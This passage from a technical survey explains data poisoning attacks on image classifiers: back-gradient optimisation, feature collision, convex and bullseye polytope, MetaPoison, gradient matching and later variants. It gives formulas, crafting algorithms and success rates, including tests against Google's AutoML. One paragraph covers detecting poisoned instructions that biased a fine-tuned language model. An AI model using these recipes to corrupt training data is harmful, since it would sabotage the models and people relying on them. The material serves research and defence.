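The implicit gradient applies to a model whose training loss has reached its minimum, but neural network training normally stops well before that. The Hessian is also enormous, even for a modest network. The digit classifier that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 200 billion entries, or roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. An attacker can multiply by the Hessian without storing it, but this method still assumes that training has converged.

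Their alternative, back-gradient optimisation, treats training as a finite sequence of *T* updates and differentiates through them. The procedure for one poison is as follows.

1. Train for *T* steps on the data with the poison included, and keep only the final parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to those parameters.
3. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, add the poison's effect through that update to a running total, convert the gradient from step 2 into one for the parameters before the update, and undo the update to recover those parameters.
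4. Move the poison in the direction given by the total, and start again.

In the least-squares example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and moves by 0.1 times the gradient at each step. After ten steps θ is 0.999, and differentiating through the steps gives a slope of −0.39, close to the implicit gradient's −0.4. The slope is −0.26 after five steps and +0.1 after two. The two-step slope is correct for a victim who stops there, but an attacker who simulates two steps when the victim trains for ten will move the input the wrong way.

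Undoing the updates saves memory because the attacker doesn't need to store the parameters from every step. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced back in this way. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, saying that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible. The example supports them, at least for large steps. Training moved θ from 0.5 to 0.75, but the published algorithm undoes a step using the gradient at the later point, so it returns to 0.625 instead of 0.5. The error shrinks as the step size decreases.

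Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their method on spam and ransomware detection, first with perfect knowledge and then with a surrogate learner. The attacker set the labels in both cases, since each poison began as a copy of a training example with its label changed. The training sets had 100 examples. When poisons made up 15 percent of the data, the attacker with perfect knowledge raised the spam filter's error to as much as 30 percent for two linear classifiers and 25 percent for a network with one small hidden layer.

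For a linear classifier trained on 1,000 MNIST images, poisoning less than 6 percent of the data almost doubled the overall error. A second attack, meant to make the classifier misclassify 8s as 3s, raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 percent by poisoning less than 4 percent of the data.

The attack had much less effect on the digit network with 450,000 parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisons to 1,000 images of three digits and differentiated through every layer, but the error rose only slightly, and not significantly. The same number of poisons raised a linear classifier's error from 2 to 4.3 percent. The researchers suggested that deep networks may be more resilient to so few poisons, but the experiment cannot show whether the network was robust or the gradient was poor.

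### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting parameters and the order of the data. The implicit gradient describes how a given minimum shifts when an input changes, so it doesn't predict the effect on a victim whose retraining reaches a different minimum. Training may also stop at a point that isn't a minimum, where the loss curves downwards in some directions and the formula is no longer valid. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, so that the approximated loss curves upwards in every direction.

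They tested the repair by removing single training examples from a convolutional network's training set, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters, which kept it near the same minimum of the loss. Basu and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, later concluded that influence functions fail to capture how training and test examples depend on each other in deep networks.

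An attacker who differentiates through all of training doesn't have to assume that it reaches a minimum of the loss, but the method can need an impractical amount of storage. According to Engstrom and colleagues, a naive implementation would need terabytes even for a toy problem like MNIST. Most attackers therefore simulate only a few training steps or choose poisons whose gradients align with the gradient they want. Attackers who can see only the victim's outputs have to estimate gradients from those outputs.

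### Exact gradients and better estimates

Engstrom and colleagues developed an algorithm, REPLAY, that keeps the calculation exact. It saves a few states from the training run and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one. This requires training to be deterministic, with the data order and all other randomness fixed. For a run of 1,024 steps cut into 32 segments, REPLAY stores on the order of 64 states and runs training about three times. The gradient calculation adds more work, so the attack still takes considerably more compute than training.

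Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact gradients were useless for standard training, and often infinite. A tiny change in the data could greatly alter the course of training, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the effect of a small change. They made training smoother by changing the network, for example by averaging neighbouring values instead of taking the largest and by dividing the final outputs by ten.

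They then let an attacker rewrite 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, or 2.5 percent. Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 percent, while the strongest earlier attack they tested lowered it by less than 1 point. They retrained from new random parameters in a new data order at every step of the search, so the poisons were not fitted to one particular run. Because a victim may not use a network that suits the attack, they also put the finished poisons into the training set of an ordinary network, and its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent.

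This result is much stronger evidence that deep networks are vulnerable to poisoning than the 2017 digit experiment, but it assumes a powerful attacker. The attacker knows the training set and the training algorithm, can alter labels as well as images, and can change each pixel to any valid value.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used the same method to measure how inaccurate the older estimates are. They removed random 1 percent subsets of the CIFAR-10 training data, retrained a small network, and compared its loss on test images with each method's prediction. Predictions from exact gradients had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the measured losses, against 0.25 for the best existing estimates. They fixed the starting parameters and the data order, which an outside attacker does not know. Without that knowledge, an attacker can predict only the average effect over many possible training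 runs, and a more accurate gradient cannot predict the variation between runs.

Removing an example also has a different effect from perturbing it. In the least-squares example, deleting the point (2, 2) leaves θ at 1 because the line already passes through it, but moving its input changes θ at a rate of −0.4. An estimate could therefore predict removals well but guide perturbations poorly, or the reverse.

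Influence estimates have a mixed record when run backwards to find the poisons behind a model's bad behaviour. *Delta-Influence* reports that two leading methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, often fail at this. Allowing for randomness in training seems to help. *f-INE* (2025) ranked the instructions used to fine-tune a language model, some of which had been written to make it more negative about Joe Biden. The top fifth of its ranking contained more than 60 percent of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44 percent for an earlier method, LESS.

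An attacker can use a rougher estimate of an edit's effect than a defender who has to identify individual examples, because the attacker can change many pixels at once, retrain a copy of the model and keep the edits that work. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used approximate influence functions to compute small edits to existing training examples. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, editing 0.2 percent of the training data could compete with inserting openly poisoned examples, and that the edits also transferred between network architectures.

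## How can a few correctly labelled images flip one chosen prediction?

An attacker with a copy of the victim's frozen feature extractor can look for an image that a person would put in the attacker's chosen class but whose features are almost the same as the target input's. If that image is in the training set, a final layer that fits its label will probably give the target the same label, so the attacker does not need to work out how edits to the image would change training.

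### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues introduced this attack in Poison Frogs and called the match a feature collision. Let φ(*x*) be the features of an image *x*, *x*ₜ the target input and *x*ᵦ the base input. The poison is the image that minimises a sum of two distances:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The feature distance pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The pixel distance, weighted by β, keeps the poison close to the base image, so that a labeller still sees the base's class. The formula doesn't include the victim's other training images, so the attacker can make the poison without them.

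The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates two steps, with λ as the step size:

1. Change the pixels in the direction that reduces the feature distance fastest: $\hat{x}=x-\lambda\nabla_x\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_t)\|^2$.
2. Move the result part of the way back to the base: $x=(\hat{x}+\lambda\beta x_b)/(1+\lambda\beta)$.

If λβ is 0.25 and step 1 has raised a pixel from its base value of 100 to 110, step 2 brings it back to (110 + 25)/1.25 = 108. A pixel stays changed only if the change keeps reducing the feature distance enough to offset this pull. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target, the smallest distance between any two training images.

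They tested the attack on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task, with the same frozen network. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding a single poison to the training set and training a new final layer each time. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with the 57 percent success rate that Koh and Liang reported for one altered image. The poisoned models gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6 percent. Test accuracy fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 points, and never by more than 0.4.

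Shafahi and colleagues found that one poison rotated the final layer's decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees relative to that of a model trained on clean data. Most of the rotation happened in the first pass through the data, which suggests that the attack does not depend on the victim training for long.

### Why the frozen network gave way so easily

The final layer had 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and only 1,801 training images to fit. Each image puts one condition on the weights. Because there were fewer images than weights, and no duplicate images, many settings of the weights fit every image exactly, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy *u* + 2*v* = 1. Training could therefore give the poison its label without getting any other image wrong. If the images had far outnumbered the weights, training could not have fit them all exactly, and it might have misclassified one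 unusual dog among thousands.

Adding classes does not remove this slack, because each class has its own set of weights. Shafahi and colleagues added a third class of 900 cat images, for a total of 2,700 clean images and 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights. All 100 attacks they tried on this version also succeeded.

Spare weights let the victim fit the poison, but the attacker must still produce a collision, which can be harder. Xu and colleagues attacked a frozen ResNet-18, a common image network with 512 features, whose new final layer had to sort 2,500 CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. That layer has about 5,120 weights, so it could also fit all of them. Yet feature collision flipped only 28.4 percent of the easiest targets and 1.2 percent of the hardest. Image size is a likely reason. A CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker only 3,072 pixel values to control 512 features, while the photographs in the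 dog-and-fish task have many times more. Shafahi and colleagues also noticed that larger base images needed fewer rounds.

### What happens when all the layers retrain

When all layers are retrained, a single poisoned image may move back to its own class in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues found this with a small network already trained on CIFAR-10. Before retraining, their poisoned frog overlapped with the target, an airplane. Afterwards the two were apart again, and the decision boundary had hardly moved.

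The poison relied on flaws in the network's early layers that turned small pixel changes into airplane features. Because the poison was labelled "frog", retraining corrected those flaws. Making a poison and training the network on it therefore work against each other, and one poison may not be enough even when the target is an unusual member of its class.

Their remedy was to put a faint copy of the target into each base image before running the algorithm:

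$$x_b\leftarrow\gamma\,x_t+(1-\gamma)\,x_b$$

With an opacity γ of 0.3, a pixel of 100 in the frog and 200 in the airplane becomes 130 in the poison. The poison now contains some of the target, which the early layers cannot remove by correcting a flaw. Shafahi and colleagues also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, so the network had to find features that separate the airplane from all 50 at once, and it usually failed. The boundary still moved by only fractions of a degree, but this time the retrained layers moved the target into the poisons' class.

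With 50 poisons at 30 percent opacity, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60 percent of 30 trials. Success rose with the number of poisons and was lower at 20 percent opacity. When the classes were airplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded on 53 percent of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70 percent of the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. An attacker who can choose among targets can therefore succeed more often by picking low-confidence ones.

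The overlay, the feature collision and the variety of bases all seem necessary. Shafahi and colleagues left out each one in turn, using one example target, and the attack failed every time. Poisons made from a single base failed because training on many perturbed copies of one image is known to make a network robust to such perturbations.

The 60 percent result has two limitations. The network had only 74.5 percent test accuracy before poisoning, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95 percent on the same images. The overlay is also a large change for a clean-label attack. At 30 percent opacity it can shift a pixel by up to 76 of 255 steps, and it exceeds a cap of 16 wherever the two pictures differ by more than about 53. Shafahi and colleagues found overlays at this strength often hard to recognise, but conceded that the frogs made to attack airplanes did not always look clean. *MetaPoison*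 later reported much higher success with far fewer poisons under the same fine-tuning conditions, using a method that does not rely on collisions.

### Surrounding the target

A collision computed on one feature extractor may not be a collision on another, so an attacker who has to guess the victim's network needs a looser condition. Zhu and colleagues found that making the poisons collide with the target on several surrogate networks at once rarely worked on networks outside that set. It also left visible traces, because forcing hundreds or thousands of features to match on every surrogate makes a picture look more like the target. In their example, the attacker wanted a fish classified as a hook. One of the poisoned hook pictures had acquired a fish's tail, and another contained almost a whole fish.

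They proposed placing the poisons around the target instead of on top of it. This works because of a simple property of linear classifiers, which is easiest to see with two features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and calls the input a ship if the result is positive. Let two poisons have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the target be their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The three scores are:

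$$s(1,0)=w_1+b,\qquad s(0,1)=w_2+b,\qquad s(0.5,0.5)=0.5\,w_1+0.5\,w_2+b$$

Whatever the weights are, the target's score is the average of the two poisons' scores, so if both poisons have positive scores, the target does too. Every linear classifier that labels both poisons as ships therefore also labels the target as a ship. For example, with weights 3 and −1 and a constant of 2, the poisons score 5 and 1 and the target scores 3.

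The argument holds for any weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The weighted averages of two poisons form the line segment between them, those of three form a triangle, and those of more form a solid shape called a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the ship score's lead over every other class's score.

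A target outside the polytope has no such guarantee. For example, the point (0.2, 0.2) is off the segment between the two poisons, and a classifier that adds the two features and subtracts 0.5 scores each poison 0.5 but this point −0.1. Being close to one poison is not enough either. A poison at (0.5, 0.7) is only 0.2 away from a target at (0.5, 0.5), but a boundary where the second feature equals 0.6 separates them. The two poisons that do guarantee the result are each about 0.7 away from that target.

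The polytope attack therefore requires less knowledge of the victim's features than a collision attack. A collision requires the poison to be almost exactly where the victim's extractor puts the target, whereas a polytope only requires the target to land somewhere among the poisons. If the victim's extractor put the target at (0.7, 0.3), it would still lie between the two poisons, but a single poison at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), would miss it by 0.28.

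The guarantee almost never applies exactly in a real network, because five poisons span at most four dimensions and a feature space has hundreds. On an unfamiliar extractor, the target will nearly always lie slightly outside the polytope. Zhu and colleagues argue that their method still has an advantage over collisions in these cases. If a miss of up to some distance ρ is harmless, a collision succeeds only when the target lies within ρ of the nearest poison, while the polytope method succeeds when the target lies within ρ of any part of the polytope, which is a larger region.

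### Several surrogates at once

The attacker does not know the victim's extractor, so the polytope has to enclose the target on many extractors. With *m* surrogates φ₁ to φₘ and *k* poisons *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, Zhu and colleagues solve:

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c_{ij}\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\varphi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\varphi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi_i(x_t)\|^2}\quad\text{with}\quad c_{ij}\ge 0,\;\;\sum_{j}c_{ij}=1$$

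The perturbation size is also capped. The coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ are the proportions in which the poisons are mixed to reproduce the target. Each surrogate has its own proportions, so the target can be near one corner of the polytope on one network and near a different corner on another. Dividing by the length of the target's features stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

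The algorithm finds the best shares for the current poisons on each surrogate, takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels, clips the pixels to the cap, and repeats. Zhu and colleagues also kept dropout on. Dropout turns off a random selection of a network's internal values at each step, so every surrogate behaves slightly differently each time. This gives the attacker some of the benefit of a larger collection of surrogates without the extra memory.

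Zhu and colleagues' main result is a success rate of over 50 percent with 1 percent of the training set poisoned. The victim had a network pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new final layer on another 500, of which five were poisoned pictures of ships. The attacker targeted 50 frog images, one at a time, using 18 surrogates made from six network designs with three dropout rates each. Of the eight victims tested, six had the same designs as the surrogates but different random starting parameters, and two had designs the attacker had not used. The success rate was near or above 50 percent in most cases, while the collision attack on the same surrogates never exceeded 50 percent.

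The attacker had several advantages in this test. The surrogates had learned from the same 48,000 images as the victims. The perturbation size was 25.5 of 255, about three times the cap that Schwarzschild and colleagues later adopted. Zhu and colleagues also chose the victims' training settings so that the final layer would fit all 500 images, including the poisons. They call a victim who trains this way "rational", because networks often keep improving after they fit their training data.

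A polytope in the last layer's feature space had almost no effect when the victim retrained all its layers. Zhu and colleagues then required the poisons to surround the target at several layers of the network at once. Success rose above 60 percent on victims that shared an architecture with one of the surrogates, but the attack still worked poorly on GoogLeNet, whose architecture is quite different from the others.

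### Centring the target

The convex polytope objective has a weakness that Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, set out to fix. The loss reaches zero as soon as the target touches the polytope, so the algorithm has no reason to bring it further in. In the two-poison example, a target at (0.99, 0.01) satisfies the objective perfectly, but a slight shift on the victim's extractor would push it past the end of the segment. Aghakhani and colleagues fixed every share at 1/*k*, so the poisons' average has to match the target:

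$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\varphi_i(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varphi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

The bullseye loss is still much looser than the collision loss, although the formulas look alike. If two poisons are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the target is at (0.5, 0.5), the bullseye loss is zero because the poisons' average equals the target. The collision loss adds up each poison's squared distance from the target, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Zhu and colleagues had described collision on several surrogates as a special case of their own objective with equal shares, but Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong.

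Fixing the shares also removed the slowest part of the computation. With the victims and targets of the original test, 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes for bullseye polytope and 1,002 minutes for convex polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues got their best results by averaging the features over several random dropout draws per step. With three draws, the attack took 88 minutes. Its success rate was on average 7.44 points higher than convex polytope's when the victim trained only the final layer, and 26.75 points higher when the victim retrained all layers.

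They ran nine versions of the attack with fixed but unequal shares to check that the centring itself was responsible. The attack generally did better when the shares were more even, especially on network designs the attacker had not used.

Results on the frog-to-ship test somewhat overstate how well all these attacks work. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair against eight victim models, and frog to ship was the easiest, with 35 successes in 40 attempts. That result came from only five frogs, and the success rate over all 50 frogs was 47.25 percent. The average across the 90 pairs was 40.83 percent.

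They also varied the two budgets, using a shorter run of 800 rounds. Going from three poisons to ten raised the success rate from 28 to 57.75 percent. Larger perturbations helped only up to a point:

| Perturbation size (of 255) | About 2.5 | About 8 | About 13 | 25.5 | 51 | 76.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with five poisons | 4.5% | 33% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 39.8% | 43.3% |

Most failures happened because some of the victim's ordinary frog pictures lay so close to the target that the final layer still classified it as a frog. The layer often classified a few of the poisoned ships as frogs too. With five poisons, the victims classified only about 84 percent of them as ships, so the condition behind the polytope guarantee did not hold. More poisons can outnumber the nearby frogs, but changing the same five pictures more strongly does not help once they surround the target.

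The attack is strongest when the attacker has the victim's frozen extractor. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) made 500 poisons per attack in that setting on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of trials against an undefended victim, compared with 15 to 35 percent for feature collision. Success still depends on the target. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, bullseye polytope flipped 94.7 percent of the easiest targets but 49.8 percent of the hardest.

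Attackers seldom know which photograph the victim will test. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's features in their objective with the average features of several photographs of the same object, and tried this on 14 cars photographed from all sides. When the victim trained only the final layer, the attack succeeded on 49.56 percent of views not used to make the poisons, more than 16 percentage points higher than with a single photograph. It still took only five poisons.

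## How can perturbations survive training from scratch?

Feature collision and convex polytope attacks need a feature space that already exists, so an attacker targeting a network that starts from random weights has to influence the course of training.

### Looking two steps ahead

In *MetaPoison* (2020), W. Ronny Huang, Jonas Geiping and colleagues made perturbations that survive training from scratch. They traced a poison's effect through only two training steps, rather than a whole run, starting from many different points in training. Poisons made with a single surrogate network overfitted to its current weights and failed on new networks, so the team used 24 surrogates.

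The attacker first trains the surrogates to different stages, from none at all to 23 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and picks the base inputs. The attacker then repeats this loop 60 times:

1. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the current poisons.
2. Measure the adversarial loss of each copy.
3. Average the 24 losses and compute the gradient of that average with respect to the poisons' pixels, going back through both training steps.
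4. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers the average, and cut back any change that exceeds the limits.
5. Discard the copies and train each original surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Replace any surrogate that has reached the last epoch with a new, randomly initialised one.

Step 5 repeatedly exposes the poisons to new networks. When Huang and colleagues kept the same starting weights throughout, the attack succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they replaced them. Looking only one training step ahead produced weaker poisons, but looking two to nine steps ahead worked about equally well.

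The loop never produces poisons that change the target's class within two training steps. In one test, the average adversarial loss fell from about 9 to about 4, but the target only changes class when the loss is below 0. However, a victim that trains for 200 epochs in batches of 125 takes 80,000 steps, and many small changes in the same direction add up.

The poisons stay inconspicuous because the perturbation size is limited to 8 and a second change can shift the image's colours by at most 0.04 on the scale of a standard colour space. The colour shift gives these poisons slightly more freedom than others with the same perturbation size.

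### From one poisoned dog to a commercial service

Huang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by altering dog images to cause errors on target bird images, and frog images to cause errors on target airplane images. For each pair of classes, they chose ten targets and trained six victim models from scratch per target. With a poison budget of 1 percent, or 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the network and the pair. Success fell most steeply between budgets of 1 and 0.1 percent. Some attacks still worked at 0.01 percent, or five images, and a single altered dog image occasionally changed a small ResNet's prediction for the target. Feature collision failed at every budget in the same test.

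These victims trained without weight decay, which keeps weights small, and without data augmentation, the usual random cropping and flipping of training images. Turning augmentation on lowered success somewhat but did not stop the attack. The poisons also transferred between three quite different networks. Those made on the small ResNet succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on the other two, but those made on a VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network.

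Their hardest test was Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier on whatever data a customer uploads and hides the network and training settings. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisoned dogs crafted using the ResNet, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a budget of 0.5 percent, the attack succeeded more than 15 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because with 20 models a single success changes the rate by 5 points. The poisons can therefore work on an unknown network and training procedure, but the attackers still knew the rest of the training set because they had uploaded it themselves.

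An attacker who posts images online can't be sure that a scraper will collect all of them, but this mattered little in an experiment by Huang and colleagues. They made 5,000 poisons together and used only 500, which worked better than 500 made as a complete set.

The attack is also more flexible than feature collision because the attacker can write any goal into the adversarial loss. For example, poisoned bird images can cause the model to misclassify a target bird, as someone might do to escape a face recognition system. Counting any wrong class as a success, this worked in every trial with birds and in 95 percent of trials with airplanes. But the poison budget was 10 percent of CIFAR-10, as many images as an entire class contains.

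### Copying the direction of a gradient

A mislabelled copy of the target works as a poison because its gradient moves the weights towards misclassifying the target whenever the victim trains on it. Geiping and colleagues asked whether correctly labelled images could produce a similar gradient.

They start from one surrogate trained on clean data and hold its weights θ fixed. Let *g*ₐᵈᵥ be the gradient of the loss for the target with the attacker's label, and let *g*ₚ be the sum of the gradients for the *P* poisons with their own correct labels:

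$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_t;\theta),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The attacker changes the pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_p(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\;\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. It ignores their lengths, which vary greatly during training. For small, thin networks, however, Geiping and colleagues found that also matching the lengths made the attack stronger. With only one poison and no limit on the perturbation size, the best solution would be a copy of the target.

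The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas a feature collision involves only the second-to-last layer. The calculation uses just the poisons, the target and one trained network, so the attacker does not need the rest of the training set.

### Why an ordinary training step helps the attacker

Let *A*(θ) again be the adversarial loss, and suppose the victim takes a training step of size α along the gradient *g* of its own training loss, so that θ becomes θ − α*g*. For a small step, calculus gives

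$$A(\theta-\alpha g)\;\approx\;A(\theta)-\alpha\,\langle g_{\text{adv}},g\rangle\;=\;A(\theta)-\alpha\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$$

where γ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and the attacker's loss falls, although the victim was only trying to lower its own.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, currently (3, 4), and the attacker's loss is half the sum of their squares, or 12.5. The gradient of this loss is (3, 4). If the training gradient is (5, 0), the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 15/25 = 0.6, far from a perfect match. A training step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (2.5, 4) and lowers the attacker's loss to 11.125. The formula predicts 12.5 − 0.1 × 15 = 11.

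The small error comes from the curvature of the loss, and it grows with the square of the step size. At a step size of 1.5, the weights in the example jump to (−4.5, 4) and the attacker's loss rises to 18.125. If *L* is the fastest rate at which the gradient of *A* can change, the loss is certain to fall as long as

$$\alpha<\frac{2\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\cos\gamma}{L\,\|g\|}$$

In the example *L* is 1 and the limit is 1.2. Geiping and colleagues prove a slightly stricter version. Their main statement inverts the ratio of the two lengths, but the proof in their appendix has it as given here. They also prove that if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number and the steps remain small enough, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. This does not guarantee success, because the loss can level off while the model still classifies the target correctly.

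The assumption about the cosine is the weakest part of the argument, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, but the victim starts from different weights and passes through thousands of others. The poisons are also only a small part of the data that determines *g*. If the gradient (5, 0) in the example comes from the poisons alone, and they make up 1 percent of a batch, they contribute only 0.15 to the product ⟨*g*ₐᵈᵥ, *g*⟩. If the product for the average clean image is −0.2, the clean images outweigh the poisons and the attacker's loss rises.

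Mini-batches add noise. In random batches of 128 images with a poison budget of 1 percent, about 28 percent of batches contain no poison, and most of the others contain one or two. The attacker aligned only the sum of all the poisons' gradients, so the gradients of one or two poisons may point in a rather different direction.

Geiping and colleagues compared the attacker's gradient with the gradient of each batch while a ResNet-18 trained. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between the two was positive with or without poisons. It later turned negative for the network trained on clean data, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the attacker's class, but it stayed positive throughout for the poisoned network. This supports the explanation, though only for the kind of network they used to make the poisons.

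### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, batches or random augmentations. They tested each method on ten randomly drawn pairs of target and poison class, and trained eight new victims per pair. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1 percent and a perturbation size of 16, gradient matching succeeded 90 percent of the time and MetaPoison 42.5 percent. When they put the bullseye polytope and feature collision objectives into the same procedure, the attacks succeeded 3.75 and 1.25 percent of the time, respectively.

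Data augmentation made the first version of the attack much less effective. Poisons crafted with one surrogate succeeded every time against victims that did not augment their images, but only 32.5 percent of the time against victims that did. Geiping and colleagues then applied random crops, shifts and flips to the poisons during crafting and optimized the pixel changes through these transformations. This raised success against augmenting victims to 91.25 percent, still with one surrogate.

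They also run the whole search eight times from different random perturbations and keep the set with the lowest objective. More restarts improved the results even with a single surrogate. Adding surrogates gave a modest but steady gain, which was larger when the attacker also added restarts. Variety among the surrogates matters most when the victim's architecture is unfamiliar. At a perturbation size of 8, poisons made on one ResNet-18 flipped the target on 8 percent of VGG11 victims. Poisons made on two surrogates from each of three architectures, including VGG11, flipped it on 35 percent.

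The method was also the first to flip chosen predictions in modern networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The attacker used a public pretrained network as the surrogate. With a budget of 0.05 percent (roughly 640 images) and a perturbation size of 8, the attack succeeded in 80 percent of cases against a ResNet-18. Each ImageNet case used only one victim network, so with the usual ten cases, that is eight successes.

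Geiping and colleagues repeated the test on Google's service with a poisoned ImageNet, a budget of 0.1 percent and a much larger perturbation size of 32. They trained five models with one target. All five ranked the attacker's class among their top five predictions, but only one ranked it first.

Gradient matching also takes far less computation than MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, with its 24 surrogates, needs the equivalent of nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. For ImageNet that would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, while gradient matching took less than four hours. In April 2020, Huang and colleagues hoped that the computing power MetaPoison required would give researchers time to design defences. Several of the same researchers helped develop gradient matching, which appeared that September.

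### Poisons for an unhelpful victim

Because repeated training on the same poisoned data ends at different weights, the poisons may work on one victim and fail on the next. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, therefore optimise the poisons for the worst model near the one they have. In the notation above, they replace the adversarial loss *A*(θ) with

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}A(\theta+v)$$

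where *v* is a small shift of all the weights and ρ, its largest allowed length, is 0.05. The name comes from the idea of a sharp minimum, one where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply.

The change to gradient matching is small. The attacker moves the surrogate's weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest, computes *g*ₐᵈᵥ at that point, and matches it as before. He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch for 160 epochs. The table gives success rates in percent.

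| Perturbation size (of 255) | Poison budget | MetaPoison | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 42.5 | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 30.7 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 1% | 28.1 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 19.4 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 5.2 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.9 | 6.4 | 11.2 |

The standard errors are around 3 points, so the gain of 4.7 points at size 8 and 0.2 percent could be chance, but the gain of 13 points at 1 percent probably isn't. For every attack in the table, halving the perturbation size from 16 to 8 lowered the success rate more than cutting the budget to a fifth. Gradient matching also had a lower success rate here than the 90 percent Geiping et al. reported for the same size and budget. He et al. attribute this to training length, since the earlier victims trained for only 40 epochs.

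The worst nearby model has the same architecture as the surrogate, so the method does not account for victims with a different architecture. It still helped a little in that case. At size 16 and a budget of 1 percent, success on VGG11 victims rose from 42.9 to 47.6 percent. The sharpness-aware version was also much faster than adding surrogates and restarting them from new weights, with similar success rates.

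### Choosing better pictures to poison

The attacks so far perturb whichever training images the attacker picks. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the attacker instead generates the base images with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. At each step, the attacker steers the picture towards the intended class and, much more weakly, towards a low value of the gradient-matching objective. The attacker then runs ordinary gradient matching on the generated images and keeps only the best poisons.

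This mainly helps with very small budgets. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation size of 16, 50 poisons succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for gradient matching from ordinary images. On ImageNet, 100 poisons at the same size succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent. The attack transferred less well to other architectures. A hundred poisons made on a ResNet-18 flipped the target on 52.5 percent of ResNet-34 victims and 13.75 percent of MobileNet-V2 victims.

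Human annotators gave the generated images their intended label 96.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than they labelled real CIFAR-10 images correctly. However, they saw the base images before gradient matching perturbed them. The attacker also needs most or all of the victim's training data to train the diffusion model, a much stronger assumption than gradient matching requires.

### Recent measurements

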